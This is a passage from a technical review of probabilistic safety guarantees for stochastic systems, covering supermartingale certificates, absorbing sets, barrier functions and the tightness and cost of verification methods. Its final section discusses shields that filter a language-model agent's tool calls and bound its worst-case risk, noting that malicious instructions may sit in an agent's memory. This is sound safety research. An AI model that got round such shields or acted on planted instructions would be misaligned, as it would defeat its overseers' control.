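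A k-inductive certificate makes use of this. The expected value of V may rise by up to c in one step, but after k steps it must be no higher than it was at the beginning. An allowance of c alone would give a bound that gets weaker as the horizon grows, and the k-step condition removes that dependence. With b = 1, Oumer and colleagues give the bound as:

risk ever ≤ k·a + k(k − 1)·c / 2

The proof splits the run into k interleaved sequences. For k = 2, these are the even-numbered and odd-numbered steps. V is a supermartingale along each sequence, and its expected starting value is at most a + i·c on the sequence that begins at step i. Applying Ville's inequality to each sequence and adding the resulting bounds gives the formula.

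For the file agent with k = 2 and c = 0.0001, the formula gives a bound of 6.01%, about twice the original 3%. The bound is higher because it allows for systems that could enter the unsafe set and leave it again between two checks. The file agent's Harm state is permanent in the model, so an agent that does harm at step 7 is still in Harm at step 8. Checking only the even-numbered steps is therefore enough, and the 3% bound still holds.

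Oumer and colleagues also allow several functions to be used in sequence over the first few steps, and only the last has to meet a condition that holds indefinitely. They tested these certificates on the halving example. The search for a certificate normally starts with a template, such as all cubic polynomials, and uses an optimiser to look for the coefficients that give the lowest bound.

| Certificate | Proven bound on risk |
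|---|---|
| One cubic | 99.4% |
| One polynomial of degree six | 89.2% |
| Two cubics in turn | 85.9% |
| One polynomial of degree ten | 61.1% |
| Three cubics in turn, with k = 2 | 60.5% |

Three cubics do slightly better than one polynomial of degree ten, but every bound in the table is far above the true risk. From its starting range, x jumps over the unsafe band to roughly 1 to 1.15. It would land in the band only if the noise were at least nine standard deviations from the mean. The risk before x leaves the modelled region is below one in a billion billion. Oumer and colleagues attribute the weak bounds to how close the system comes to the unsafe band, but the shape of the functions also matters. A tight certificate for this system must be high on a narrow band and low on both sides of it, and a single cubic cannot bend sharply enough.

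## When can a guarantee over unlimited time exist at all?

A supermartingale certificate bounds risk for all time, but some systems, such as the endless version of the file agent, have no useful certificate. *Characterization and Computation of Infinite-Horizon Specifications over Markov Processes* (Tkachev and Abate, 2012) shows when a guarantee is impossible for a large class of systems, those with a compact safe set and a weakly continuous process. In these systems, the chance of staying safe forever is zero from every state unless the safe set contains an absorbing subset, which the system can never leave once it enters. Low risk at every step is therefore not enough for a guarantee over unlimited time.

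### What the conditions mean

An absorbing subset can be a single state such as Stop, or a region in which the system keeps moving.

When the state is described by a fixed number of real numbers, a set of states is compact if it is bounded and includes its boundary. The safe temperatures, from 17.5 to 22°C, form a compact set if both end points count as safe. When the possible states form a list, as the file agent's do, compact means finite.

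A process is weakly continuous if a small change in the current state only slightly changes the distribution of the next state.

A small example shows that both conditions matter. A number x is multiplied at each step by a fresh draw from the standard normal distribution, and values from −1 to 1 count as safe. Zero is absorbing, since zero times anything is zero. The average of x² never rises, so by Ville's inequality a run that starts at 0.1 has at most a 1% chance of ever leaving the safe set.

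If zero itself counts as unsafe, the safe set no longer includes all of its boundary, so it isn't compact. It also has no absorbing subset, because a large enough draw can take any nonzero number out of range. Yet a run from 0.1 has at least a 99% chance of staying safe forever, since it gets ever closer to zero without reaching it. Much the same happens if zero stays in the safe set but a run at exactly zero jumps to 2. That jump breaks weak continuity, because runs starting very close to zero stay close to it. Tkachev and Abate use examples of this form to show that the theorem fails if either condition is dropped.

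### Why the theorem holds

Let A_n be the set of safe states from which the chance of harm within n steps is zero. The proof follows these sets as n grows.

1. The sets can only shrink. A state belongs to A_{n+1} if it is safe and the next state is certain to be in A_n. The states that belong to every A_n are safe forever with probability 1, and together they form the largest absorbing subset.
2. Suppose there is no absorbing subset, so that no state belongs to every A_n. Compactness and weak continuity make each A_n compact, and a shrinking sequence of non-empty compact sets always has a point in common. Some set in the sequence, say A_m, must therefore be empty.
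3. Every safe state then has a positive chance of harm within m steps. By compactness and continuity again, some safe state has the highest chance of surviving m steps. Call that chance ρ. It is below 1.
4. A run that survives m steps is in a safe state again, so its chance of surviving another m steps is also at most ρ. The chance of surviving km steps is at most ρᵏ, which goes to zero as k grows.

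In the endless version of the file agent, A₀ contains Normal and Elevated. Elevated drops out of A₁ because it can lead straight to Harm, and Normal drops out of A₂ because it can lead to Elevated, so m is 2. The risk of harm within two steps is 0.001 from Normal and 0.012 from Elevated, so ρ is 0.999. The chance of surviving 1,000 steps is therefore at most 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 61%, and the actual chance is 33%.

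In the stopping version, Stop is an absorbing subset. An agent that starts in Normal has a 40/41 chance of reaching Stop before Harm, and the same chance of staying safe forever. Tkachev and Abate show that these two probabilities are always equal under a stronger continuity condition, which every finite model meets.

For a finite model, an algorithm can find the largest absorbing subset in time proportional to the square of the number of safe states. It depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their probabilities. Continuous systems are harder. The survey *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021) reports an extension of the theorem to systems with a controller, but found no computational method for locating absorbing sets in continuous systems. Tkachev and Abate argue that using another technique would not avoid this difficulty, because any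 general method for unlimited horizons has to determine whether an absorbing subset exists.

### Noise with no upper limit

Gaussian (normally distributed) noise can exceed any bound with positive probability. Suppose a controller returns a room to the middle of its safe temperature range at every step, before Gaussian noise disturbs it. If it takes a disturbance of at least six standard deviations to push the room out of range, the chance of that is about 2 in a billion per step. At one step a minute, the room stays in range for more than 900 years on average. But no part of the range is absorbing, so the chance of staying in range forever is zero.

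A better controller wouldn't help, since the noise acts after the controller has chosen its action. *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (Fushimi, Hoshino and Nishimura, 2025) therefore presents controllers that limit the chance of leaving the safe set within a fixed number of steps.

The exception is noise that vanishes somewhere in the safe set, as it does at zero in the multiplication example. Even then, the guarantee may not extend to other starting states. If the normal draws have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, zero is still absorbing, but every run that starts anywhere else eventually leaves the range from −1 to 1. This is because the logarithm of the distance from zero follows a random walk, which drifts down when the standard deviation is 1 and up when it is 2. The theorem therefore gives a necessary condition for a particular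 starting state to be safe, but someone still has to calculate the chance of reaching the absorbing subset from that state.

Tkachev and Abate do this for a two-dimensional system whose noise also vanishes at a central point. A certificate valid near the centre shows that a run that gets close enough has at most a 2% chance of later leaving the safe set. This reduces the unlimited-time problem to 50 steps of dynamic programming. The computation took 24 hours on an ordinary PC, and the resulting probabilities could be off by as much as 0.232.

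Real disturbances may always have some limit, but whether a guarantee over unlimited time exists then depends on a part of the distribution that nobody has observed. A thousand measurements of the room would look the same whether the noise was Gaussian or cut off just below six standard deviations, yet the chance of staying in range forever is 0 if the noise is Gaussian and 1 if it is cut off.

### How a tiny error can have an unlimited effect

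Tkachev and Abate give a general argument for this sensitivity. They start with any process that has a positive chance of staying safe forever from at least one state, and a small number δ. They then define a second process that moves as the original does with probability 1 − δ at each step. With probability δ, it draws its next state from another distribution, which assigns a positive probability v to the unsafe set.

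- Over one step, the chance of any event differs between the two processes by at most δ.
- Over T steps, the two risks differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ᵀ, which is no more than Tδ, because the processes behave identically until the first replacement.
- Over unlimited time, the second process does harm with certainty. Its hazard is at least δv at every step, so its chance of surviving n steps is at most (1 − δv)ⁿ.

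In the original process, some states have a chance of staying safe forever that is 1 or as close to 1 as one likes. In each safe state, this chance equals its average over the next state, counting unsafe states as zero. Any multiple of a solution to these equations is another solution, and the true chances are the largest solution that never exceeds 1. If their highest value were only 0.5, doubling them all would give a larger solution that still never exceeds 1, which is a contradiction. So for some states the error in the model, however small δ is, changes the answer from nearly 1 to 0.

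A table of transition probabilities fitted to an agent's logs can't support an unlimited guarantee any more than testing can, because a negligible change to the table can remove every absorbing subset. Giving a range for each probability doesn't help if the ranges allow even a tiny chance of harm from every safe state, because the worst-case risk over unlimited time is then 100%. The guarantee requires knowing that certain transitions have probability exactly zero.

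The file agent's guarantee depends on it having zero chance of leaving Stop. Suppose a stopped agent restarts in Normal with probability one in a million per step, perhaps because a server reboots and launches its old jobs.

| Steps | Time at one step a minute | Risk if Stop is permanent | Risk with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2.439% | 2.441% |
| 1 million | 1.9 years | 2.439% | 4.8% |
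| 10 million | 19 years | 2.439% | 23.6% |
| 100 million | 190 years | 2.439% | 91.5% |
| Unlimited | | 2.439% | 100% |

Each restart gives the agent another 1 in 41 chance of doing harm before it next stops, and the restarts never end, so the 2.4% bound for all time would be false. The mean time to harm is about 40 million steps, or 76 years. Nobody would discover the problem by watching the agent for a month, and a risk that takes decades to build up might be acceptable for most purposes.

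The certificate from the stopping version now fails in one row, Stop, where its value is 0 but its expected value one step later is 0.00000003. Allowing for that rise at every step gives a bound of 3% plus 0.000003 percentage points per step. The bound is still only 3.003% at 1,000 steps, but it passes 100% after about 32 million steps.

### A margin that grows

An unlimited guarantee can exist without an absorbing subset if the safe set isn't compact. Suppose a user keeps several backups of a file. Each day the number of intact copies rises by one with probability 0.6 and falls by one with probability 0.4, and harm means having none left. The safe states are 1, 2, 3 and so on. No subset of them is absorbing, because from k copies the next k changes are all losses with probability 0.4ᵏ. Yet the chance of ever losing the last copy is (2/3)ᵏ, which is below 1 and shrinks as k grows.

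The function V(k) = (2/3)ᵏ is a certificate for this walk. It equals 1 at zero copies, and its expected value after one step from k copies is:

0.6 × (2/3)ᵏ⁺¹ + 0.4 × (2/3)ᵏ⁻¹ = 0.4 × (2/3)ᵏ + 0.6 × (2/3)ᵏ = (2/3)ᵏ

Ville's inequality then bounds the risk at (2/3)ᵏ. The bound is exact because every run either reaches zero copies, where V is 1, or climbs without limit, and V goes to 0. The average of V never changes, so the share of runs that end at 1 must equal the starting value. A user with 10 copies has a 1.7% chance of ever losing them all, and one with 20 copies has a 0.03% chance.

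The hazard falls quickly here because the number of copies grows by 0.2 a day on average, and each extra copy cuts the remaining risk by a third. Slower growth may not be enough for a guarantee. If gains and losses were equally likely, the surviving runs would still tend to have more and more copies, but the hazard would fall only as fast as 1/(2t). The sum of those hazards is infinite, so the user would eventually lose everything.

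Harm is also certain if the margin has an upper limit. With room for only 20 copies, the safe set is finite, so the theorem applies. A user who starts with 10 copies loses the last one after about 49,000 days on average, or 134 years. Money, storage and spare parts are all limited, so a guarantee that depends on a growing margin is hard to achieve in practice.

The risk in the walk stays low if its probabilities are slightly wrong. If the chance of a gain is 0.59 rather than 0.6, the risk when starting with 10 copies rises from 1.7% to 2.6%. But a one-in-a-million daily chance of a fire that destroys every copy at once makes harm eventually certain, as in the perturbation argument. Adding copies helps only if they also make the worst accidents less likely.

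### A closed region in which the system keeps working

A permanent stop gives an unlimited guarantee by ending the agent's work, and a growing margin needs unlimited room. For an agent that must keep working, a safe region that it can't leave is more promising. If the operating system never grants the file agent extra permissions, the agent can't move from Normal to Elevated. Normal is then absorbing by itself, so the agent can move files forever without reaching Harm. But it can never do a job that requires those permissions, and the guarantee depends on the operating system having no flaw that grants them anyway.

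In *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) turn this idea into a practical method for systems with bounded noise. They assume that the system's equations and the range of the noise are known, and that the noise can occur anywhere in that range. They then prove that a compact safe set offers a positive chance of staying safe forever exactly when it contains a robust invariant set, which is a region that no noise in the range can push the system out of. Unlike the probabilities in a fitted table, such a region doesn't depend on how likely each noise value is.

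In one of their examples, a point moves in a disk of radius 1. Each step multiplies its position by 0.5 + (0.4 + r²)d, where r is its distance from the centre and d is noise between −1 and 1. If r² is at most 0.1, the multiplier is between 0 and 1, so the point can't move outwards. The disk where r² ≤ 0.1, which has a tenth of the total area, is therefore closed. If d could go up to 1.1, a disk with about 5% of the total area would still be closed. With no limit on d, only the centre point would be closed.

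Wu and colleagues then extend the guarantee to points outside the small disk by using samples of the noise to bound the chance of reaching the disk safely within a few steps. Once inside, the system stays safe forever. For a point at distance 0.45 from the centre, they obtain a 94.09% chance of staying safe forever, with at least 99.9% confidence in the sampling. The method covers about 87% of the large disk, although the bound is weaker further out. An earlier finite-horizon method of theirs allows a 3% risk at every step, so its guaranteed chance of staying safe from the same point falls below 5% by step 100.

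The equations here are polynomials, which makes it feasible to find the closed region with standard optimisation software. The largest of the nine test systems has six dimensions.

### A published guarantee that turned out to be false

Mistakes about unlimited time are easy to make, even in a peer-reviewed proof. A control barrier function is a barrier function that limits a controller to actions that keep a certain condition true. One theorem in Clark (2020), *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems*, uses a function h that is positive inside the safe region and zero on its boundary. According to the theorem, a system with continuous random noise stays safe forever with probability 1 if the controller keeps the expected rate of change of h at or above −h. This is correct without noise, because h then shrinks no faster than e^(−t) and never reaches zero.

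*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (Clark and Fan, 2023) refutes the claim with a simple counterexample. (Clark is the same person in both papers.) Let x follow Brownian motion, the continuous-time version of a fair random walk. Let the safe states be x ≥ 0, and let h = x. The expected rate of change of h is zero, which is above −h whenever h is positive, so the condition holds. But if x starts at 1, it has a 32% chance of going below zero by time 1 and a 92% chance by time 100, and it is certain to do so eventually.

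The proof divided time into periods when h was above a chosen level and periods when it was below, and established a bound on each period in turn. This works only if the periods together cover all of time. Once Brownian motion first reaches a level, it crosses that level infinitely many times within any length of time, however short. All the dividing points therefore fall at the same moment, and the periods cover no time after it. Five later papers had used the false guarantee, according to So and colleagues. In 2025, Clark agreed in *Author's Reply to ‘Comment(s) on “Control barrier functions for stochastic systems”’* that the theorem is incorrect.

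The original paper also had a theorem about reciprocal barrier functions, which grow to infinity at the boundary. Its proof used the same faulty step, but So and colleagues found a different proof, so that guarantee stands. From it they derived a corrected condition for h. If μ is the expected rate of change of h and σ is the strength of its noise, the controller must ensure that

μ ≥ σ²/h − h²α(h)

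where α is an increasing function that is zero at h = 0. Near the boundary the last term is negligible, so the controller has to push the system back with a force that grows like σ²/h. With σ = 1, that means a push of about 100 when h is 0.01 and 10,000 when h is 0.0001.

A push that grows without limit can still be too weak. With σ = 1, So and colleagues show that a push of 1/√h leaves a positive chance of reaching the boundary, while a push of 1/(2h) prevents it. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability* (Nishimura and Hoshino, 2022) gives other conditions for safety with probability 1, and a barrier function that instead provides a probability of staying safe.

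The corrected guarantee depends on a controller that reacts instantly and with unlimited force. A real motor has a maximum force, and software acts in separate steps, so the noise can carry the system across any remaining margin between one step and the next. If the safe region is bounded and the noise never vanishes inside it, either limitation brings the chance of staying safe forever back to zero.

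## How do the two methods compare in tightness and cost?

Dynamic programming and certificates both approximate the same backward recursion. Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*, use this to compare them for systems with continuous states. They prove that dynamic programming on a fine enough grid gets as close as desired to the true risk over a fixed horizon. The bound from a standard certificate may stay well above the true risk however long the search for the certificate runs, but this method needs only one optimisation for the whole horizon.

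### Certificates that may rise

The endless version of the file agent has no useful certificate for unlimited time, but it has one for a fixed horizon. The usual fixed-horizon certificate, called a c-martingale, meets the same conditions as a supermartingale certificate with b = 1, except that the expected value of V may rise by up to a constant c at each step.

Let r_n(s) again be the risk from state s with n steps to go. The induction we used to bound the recursion by a supermartingale certificate now shows that r_n(s) ≤ V(s) + nc for every n. The inequality holds for n = 0, and in every unsafe state, for the same reasons as before. Suppose it holds for n. In a safe state, r_{n+1}(s) is the average of r_n over the next state. This average is at most the expected next value of V plus nc, and therefore at most V(s) + (n + 1)c.

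If V is at most a in every starting state, the risk within T steps is at most a + cT. When c is zero, the bound doesn't depend on T, so it holds for all time.

For the endless file agent, let V be 0 in Normal, 1/90 in Elevated and 1 in Harm. The expected value of V after one step from Normal is 0.10 × 1/90 = 1/900. From Elevated it is 0.20 × 1/90 + 0.01 = 11/900, up from 10/900. V rises by exactly 1/900 on average in both cases, so the risk within T steps is at most T/900.

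These values of V come from the mean time to harm, which is 900 steps from Normal, 890 from Elevated and 0 from Harm. V is the drop in this mean time from 900 steps, divided by 900. The mean time falls by one step, on average, with each step the agent takes. No other values of V give a smaller bound of the form a + cT at any horizon below 900 steps.

The bound is loose over long horizons because it adds the same 1/900 at every step, although fewer and fewer runs are still unharmed. Chen and colleagues analyse a more general condition, in which the expected next value of V is at most V/α + β. Their induction gives:

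risk within T steps ≤ V·α^(−T) + β(1 + α^(−1) + … + α^(−(T−1)))

Setting α = 1 gives the c-martingale again. For the file agent, a better choice is 1/α = 0.99888 and β = 0.00112, with V equal to 0 in Normal, 0.0112 in Elevated and 1 in Harm. The formula then simplifies to 1 − 0.99888ᵀ, which never exceeds 100%.

| Steps | Exact risk from Normal | Bound T/900 | Bound 1 − 0.99888ᵀ |
|---|---|---|---|
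| 10 | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 100 | 10.4% | 11.1% | 10.6% |
| 500 | 42.6% | 55.6% | 42.9% |
| 900 | 63.2% | 100% | 63.5% |

So a certificate can be nearly exact over a long horizon if its form suits the system. But being free to choose α doesn't always help this much. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, a number starts at −0.9 and is multiplied at each step by a random factor between −1.5 and 0.5. The exact chance that it leaves the range from −1 to 1 within 50 steps is 23.2%. The best bound they found with polynomials of degree six was 58.9%, compared with 59.0% when α was fixed at 1.

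### A test in one dimension

Laurenti and Lahijanian compare the methods on a random walk. A point starts within 0.25 of zero and moves at each step by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. Harm means leaving the range from −1 to 1 within 10 steps, and the true probability of this is 1.2%.

| Method | Proven bound on risk |
|---|---|
| Certificate, polynomial of degree 2 | 99.9% |
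| Certificate, degree 4 | 17.3% |
| Certificate, degree 12 | 16.1% |
| Certificate, degree 16 | 16.1% |
| Certificate, neural network | 19.8% |
| Recursion on 20 cells | 24.9% |
| Recursion on 100 cells | 2.5% |

Raising the polynomial's degree from 12 to 16 brought no improvement. Laurenti and Lahijanian attribute the gap to c, which has to cover the largest expected rise in V anywhere in the safe set. The bound includes that rise at all ten steps, even for runs that stay near zero, where V might hardly rise.

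A certificate that is 0 in safe states and 1 in unsafe ones matches the true risk exactly when no steps remain. But a point at the edge of the safe range has a 50% chance of leaving at the next step, so c must be 0.5, and the bound passes 100% after two steps. To keep c small, a certificate has to start rising well inside the safe range, which raises its value at the starting state.

The recursion avoids this trade-off by computing new values for every step. The grids here use the interval models described earlier, so their bounds are certified. With only 20 cells, though, the recursion did worse than a polynomial of degree 4, because it assigns each cell the risk of its most dangerous point.

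### Searching among polynomials

The oldest automated method for finding certificates, sum-of-squares programming, searches for a polynomial V. Each condition on V requires some polynomial to be nonnegative on some region, which is hard to check directly. The method instead looks for a way to write that polynomial using squares, which can't be negative.

For example, 1 − x is negative when x is above 1, so it is not a sum of squares. It is never negative on the range from −1 to 1, however, and an identity proves this:

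1 − x = ½(1 − x)² + ½(1 − x²)

The first term is a square, and 1 − x² is at least zero on that range. A sum-of-squares program searches for V and for identities like this one at the same time. The search is a convex optimisation problem, so the solver can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. The method requires that the system's equations either be polynomials or be replaced by simpler bounds.

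*Piecewise Stochastic Barrier Functions* (Mazouz, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2024) reports tests on systems with two to eight dimensions, all over 10 steps. In a two-dimensional system with a rectangular safe region, a degree-4 polynomial took 0.01 seconds and gave a risk bound of 41.8%, while a degree-36 polynomial took 458 seconds and gave a bound of 0.8%.

They then placed two small square obstacles inside the rectangle, which polynomials handle as badly as the narrow unsafe band in the halving example. At degree 30 the bound was still 92.5%, and at degree 34 the program ran out of memory on a machine with 128 GB. For a six-dimensional drone model without obstacles, the program worked at degree 8 but ran out of memory at degree 12.

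### One value per cell

Mazouz and colleagues propose a simpler kind of function. They divide the safe region into cells and give V a single value in each. The expected next value of V is then a sum of cell values weighted by transition probabilities. As in an interval model, each probability is a range, and the condition on V must hold for the worst values in the ranges.

One of their algorithms picks the best cell values for a few sample sets of transition probabilities, then finds the allowed probabilities that make V rise most from each cell and adds them to the samples. It repeats these steps until no allowed probabilities make V rise by more than the current c. A faster algorithm uses gradient descent, adjusting the cell values a little at a time to lower the bound.

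In the rectangle without obstacles, 64 cells gave a bound of 0.8% in less than a tenth of a second, the same bound as the polynomial of degree 36. With the obstacles, 2,926 cells gave a bound of 7.3% in 69 seconds. In eight dimensions, gradient descent with 128,000 cells took 11.6 hours and gave a bound of 44%. That many cells split each dimension into only about four parts, which is too coarse for a good bound.

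Mazouz and colleagues compare their method only with other certificates. By the induction above, the recursion never gives a looser bound than a certificate on the same cells with the same ranges. Each step of the recursion does essentially the same work as one round of gradient descent, so over 10 steps the recursion should be tighter and take less computation. A certificate is more attractive over long horizons, because one set of cell values serves for every step. But c has to be tiny for the bound to remain useful. With c = 0.001, the bound is worthless by step 1,000.

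### Training a network and then checking it

A neural network can represent shapes that a polynomial of moderate degree cannot, and it can serve as a certificate for systems whose equations include sines or other neural networks. After training, a separate program must still check that the network meets the certificate's conditions in every state.

In Mazouz and colleagues' tests, training and checking the networks took about an hour for each two-dimensional system. With the obstacles present, the networks did far better than polynomials and about as well as the best cell-based certificates. The team did not test the networks in higher dimensions because of memory limits and because some systems switch between controllers.

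For unlimited horizons, the published comparisons are smaller still. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested several kinds of certificate for proving a minimum chance of reaching a target without doing harm on the way, using four two-dimensional systems. On the three systems with polynomial equations, polynomial searches took at most 18 seconds each and proved minimum chances of 65% to 90%. The polynomial search could not be used on the fourth system because its equations include a sine. Neural networks with at most eight neurons per layer proved a minimum chance of 60% there in one to three minutes.

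The choice of conditions mattered as much as the choice of function. One standard approach combines a certificate that the system stays safe forever with another that it eventually reaches the target. On the first system, this approach failed at every degree tried, while other conditions proved a 65% chance of reaching the target safely. The combined approach can't prove anything if the system is certain to leave the safe set eventually, even if it usually reaches the target long before then. Conditions that require safety only until the system reaches the target don't have this problem.

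### Why larger systems defeat these methods

An attempt to certify a large system can fail to find a suitable function, fail to verify that the function meets the required conditions, or produce a bound that is too loose. More computing power helps with some of these failures much more than with others.

A search can fail even when a certificate exists. Cao and colleagues could not train a valid network for two of their systems within the ten rounds allowed, although polynomial certificates for both took seconds to find. They could not say how to adjust the networks so that training would succeed. Searching for a controller along with its certificate is harder, because the expected next value of V then depends on both. This generally makes the problem non-convex, even for polynomials, and programs usually improve either the controller or the certificate while holding the other fixed.

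The check can fail even when the function is valid, because the bounds that Neustroev and colleagues compute for each box of states can be too loose when the box is large. When a box fails, the program halves it along every dimension, which gives 4 smaller boxes in two dimensions and 1,024 in ten. If all 1,024 fail, the next round has more than a million. If boxes still fail at a preset depth, the program stops without determining whether the system is unsafe, the network is a poor certificate or the boxes are still too large.

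Sometimes the search and the check both succeed but the bound is useless. For the eight-dimensional drone model, Mazouz and colleagues' polynomial search ran for four hours and returned a valid certificate of degree 2, but its risk bound was 100%. More computing power would allow a higher degree for the drone model, but it would do little for the one-dimensional random walk, where the bound had already stopped improving and a different kind of certificate is needed.

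### What the completeness theorems leave open

A method is complete if it has a certificate for every system that is safe enough. Several completeness theorems from 2025 and 2026 show that suitable certificates exist for large classes of systems, but they don't show how much work it takes to find them.

*Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2025) covers Markov models over unlimited time. Its theorem applies to any requirement that doesn't depend on a finite number of early steps, such as "the agent returns to Normal infinitely often". Ordinary safety fits this form if harm is permanent in the model. For every ε > 0, some certificate proves a probability within ε of the true one. If the model has finitely many states, some certificate proves the exact probability.

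The certificate in the proof assigns each state the true probability of leaving a suitable region. Anyone able to write this function down would already know the answer, so the theorem doesn't make the answer easier to find. In practice, Abate, Giacobbe and Roy search among polynomials of a chosen degree and raise the degree until time runs out. They warn that this search may end with a trivial bound.

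The test case is a gambler who starts with £10 and, at each turn, wins £1 with probability 0.51 or loses £1 with probability 0.49. The true chance of eventual ruin is (49/51)¹⁰, or 67.0%. An exponential function gives an upper bound of 67.1%, which is essentially exact because the true answer is itself exponential. Polynomials give lower bounds of 38.0% at degree 2, computed in 9 seconds, and 62.1% at degree 5, computed in 88 seconds. This problem has only one variable, and someone who knows the right form can solve it by hand.

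*Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* (Xue, 2026) proves a stronger result for fixed horizons in continuous time. It assumes that the safe region is bounded with a smooth boundary and that noise acts in every direction throughout the region. Under these assumptions, a polynomial certificate exists whenever the true risk is strictly below the required limit. If the system's equations and region descriptions are also polynomials, a sum-of-squares search finds a certificate once the degree is high enough.

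Xue's certificates depend on the time remaining as well as on the state, so they can follow the true risk as it changes. The proof begins with the exact risk as a function of state and time. This function jumps at the boundary when no time remains, so Xue shifts the clock slightly to smooth out the jump, then adds a small term so that every condition holds with a margin. A polynomial satisfies the same conditions if it and its derivatives are close enough to the resulting function and its derivatives.

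The theorem doesn't give the degree needed. A search at degree 20 could fail because the risk is too high, or because the proof needs degree 22. In Xue's one-dimensional test, the exact risk is 63.4%. Degree 8 was enough to prove a bound of 70%, but a bound of 66% required degree 16.

The number of coefficients grows quickly with both degree and dimension. A polynomial of degree 12 in two state variables and time has 455 coefficients, while one in ten state variables and time has about 1.35 million. The theorem also can't be extended to a useful guarantee over unlimited time. If noise pushes the system in every direction throughout a bounded region, no subset of that region is absorbing, so the system is certain to exit the region eventually.

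| Method | Main cost | Can more effort bring the bound close to the true risk? | Largest test with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursion on an interval grid | Cells × steps | Yes, over a fixed horizon | 4 dimensions (Nazeri and colleagues) |
| Polynomial c-martingale | Number of coefficients | Not in general | 8 dimensions, 10 steps: 100% bound in 4.1 hours; in 6 dimensions, 10% bound in 2.4 hours (Mazouz and colleagues) |
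| c-martingale with one value per cell | Number of cells | Not in general | 8 dimensions, 10 steps: 44% bound in 11.6 hours (Mazouz and colleagues) |
| Neural c-martingale | Boxes in the check | Not in general | 2 dimensions, 10 steps: 6.4% bound in 71 minutes (Mazouz and colleagues) |
| Polynomial in state and time | Number of coefficients | Yes, under the conditions above | 2 dimensions: 16% bound, exact risk 15% (Xue) |

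All the c-martingale tests in the table cover only 10 steps, which is ten minutes for an agent that acts once a minute.

### When part of the state is hidden

So far the controller has been able to observe the whole state, but many agents can't. A file agent, for instance, has to choose its actions from observations that may be the same whether or not the notes in its memory contain a malicious instruction.

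Over a fixed horizon, a computer can still find the safest or most dangerous policy by running the backward recursion over histories of actions and observations instead of over states, because there are finitely many possible histories. But their number grows exponentially with the length of the horizon. With 3 actions and 10 possible observations at each step, there are about 590 trillion histories of 10 steps.

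Over an unlimited horizon, no algorithm can always determine whether some plan reaches a goal with more than a given probability when the planner can't fully observe the state. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved this in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Related Stochastic Optimization Problems* (2003) by showing how to turn any computer program into a planning problem in which a plan that is likely to succeed exists exactly when the program eventually halts. Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a program halts.

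If we treat the unsafe set as the goal, the theorem means that no algorithm can always determine whether some policy has more than, say, a 10% chance of causing harm. Nor can any algorithm always approximate the worst-case risk, since none can always tell whether it is above 99% or below 1%, even when every problem is guaranteed to be one or the other.

The difficulty comes from having to consider every possible policy over unlimited time. If the agent's policy is known and uses finite memory, and the model has finitely many states, the agent and its surroundings form an ordinary Markov chain. The agent's risk of ever doing harm can then be found by solving a set of linear equations, as it was for the stopping version of the file agent.

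A modeller can also compute an upper bound on the risk when the policy is unknown, by assuming that the agent sees the whole state and follows the most dangerous policy. Any policy that relies on partial information is also available to an agent that sees everything, so the real risk can't be higher. The bound may be very loose, though, because it allows for an agent that knows exactly when an action will do the most damage.

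## What has been certified for tool-using language-model agents?

Nobody can write down the rule a language model uses to pick its next action, so a bound on its risk has to cover every rule it might follow. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates*, Baheri and Wei (2026) make such a bound useful by restricting the agent with a shield, a filter between the agent and its tools that lets through only the actions permitted in the current state. They then bound the probability of harm within a fixed number of tool calls for any agent behind the shield. Their test with language models covers ten calls in a simulated file system.

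### Reducing a transcript to a few facts

A language-model agent chooses each tool call after reading its transcript, which holds every prompt, call and result so far. If each transcript counted as a separate state, almost every state would be new, and past logs could not be used to predict what happens next. Engineers therefore define the state by a few yes-or-no facts that matter for safety, such as whether the agent has write permission, whether it is in a protected directory and whether it has already made an irreversible call. Four such facts give at most 16 states, however long the transcript grows.

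The actions are types of tool call, such as read or delete. If an argument affects safety, such as the path of the file to delete, the action type or the state must include it. One action, HALT, hands control to a human and ends the run. The shield lists the permitted actions for each state and always includes HALT. If the agent proposes an action that isn't listed, the surrounding software can either end the run or refuse the call and ask again.

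If the transition probabilities were known, the backward recursion for the most dangerous controller, restricted to permitted actions, would be enough to bound the risk. That bound covers every rule the agent might follow, including one that uses the whole transcript, so a developer can switch to a new language model without recomputing it.

The proof needs five assumptions:

- **Markov abstraction:** the chosen facts are detailed enough to give the model the Markov property.
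- **Irreversible harm:** a run that enters the unsafe set stays there.
- **Safe halt:** HALT always leads to a permanent safe state.
- **Independence from the controller:** the environment responds to a call in the same way whichever agent makes it.
- **Known outcomes:** for each state and action, engineers can list every possible next state, though not the probabilities.

The Markov assumption is less demanding here than it was for the file agent. A malicious instruction in the agent's notes affects which call the agent makes, but not what the file system does with that call, and the bound already allows for the worst choice of calls. The assumption fails if the engineers leave out a fact about the environment, such as whether a user has approved a change. Safe halt can fail too, since an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable.

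Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, object that shields require known dynamics, which the environments of language-model agents lack. Baheri and Wei answer part of this objection by estimating the probabilities from logs, but engineers still have to supply the right facts and a complete list of outcomes. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a shield can block an irreversible call or a breach of permissions, but there is generally no way to express "the agent's reasoning is correct" as a property of the state. A shield therefore won't catch a wrong answer that the agent gives with confidence.

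### From logs to worst-case probabilities

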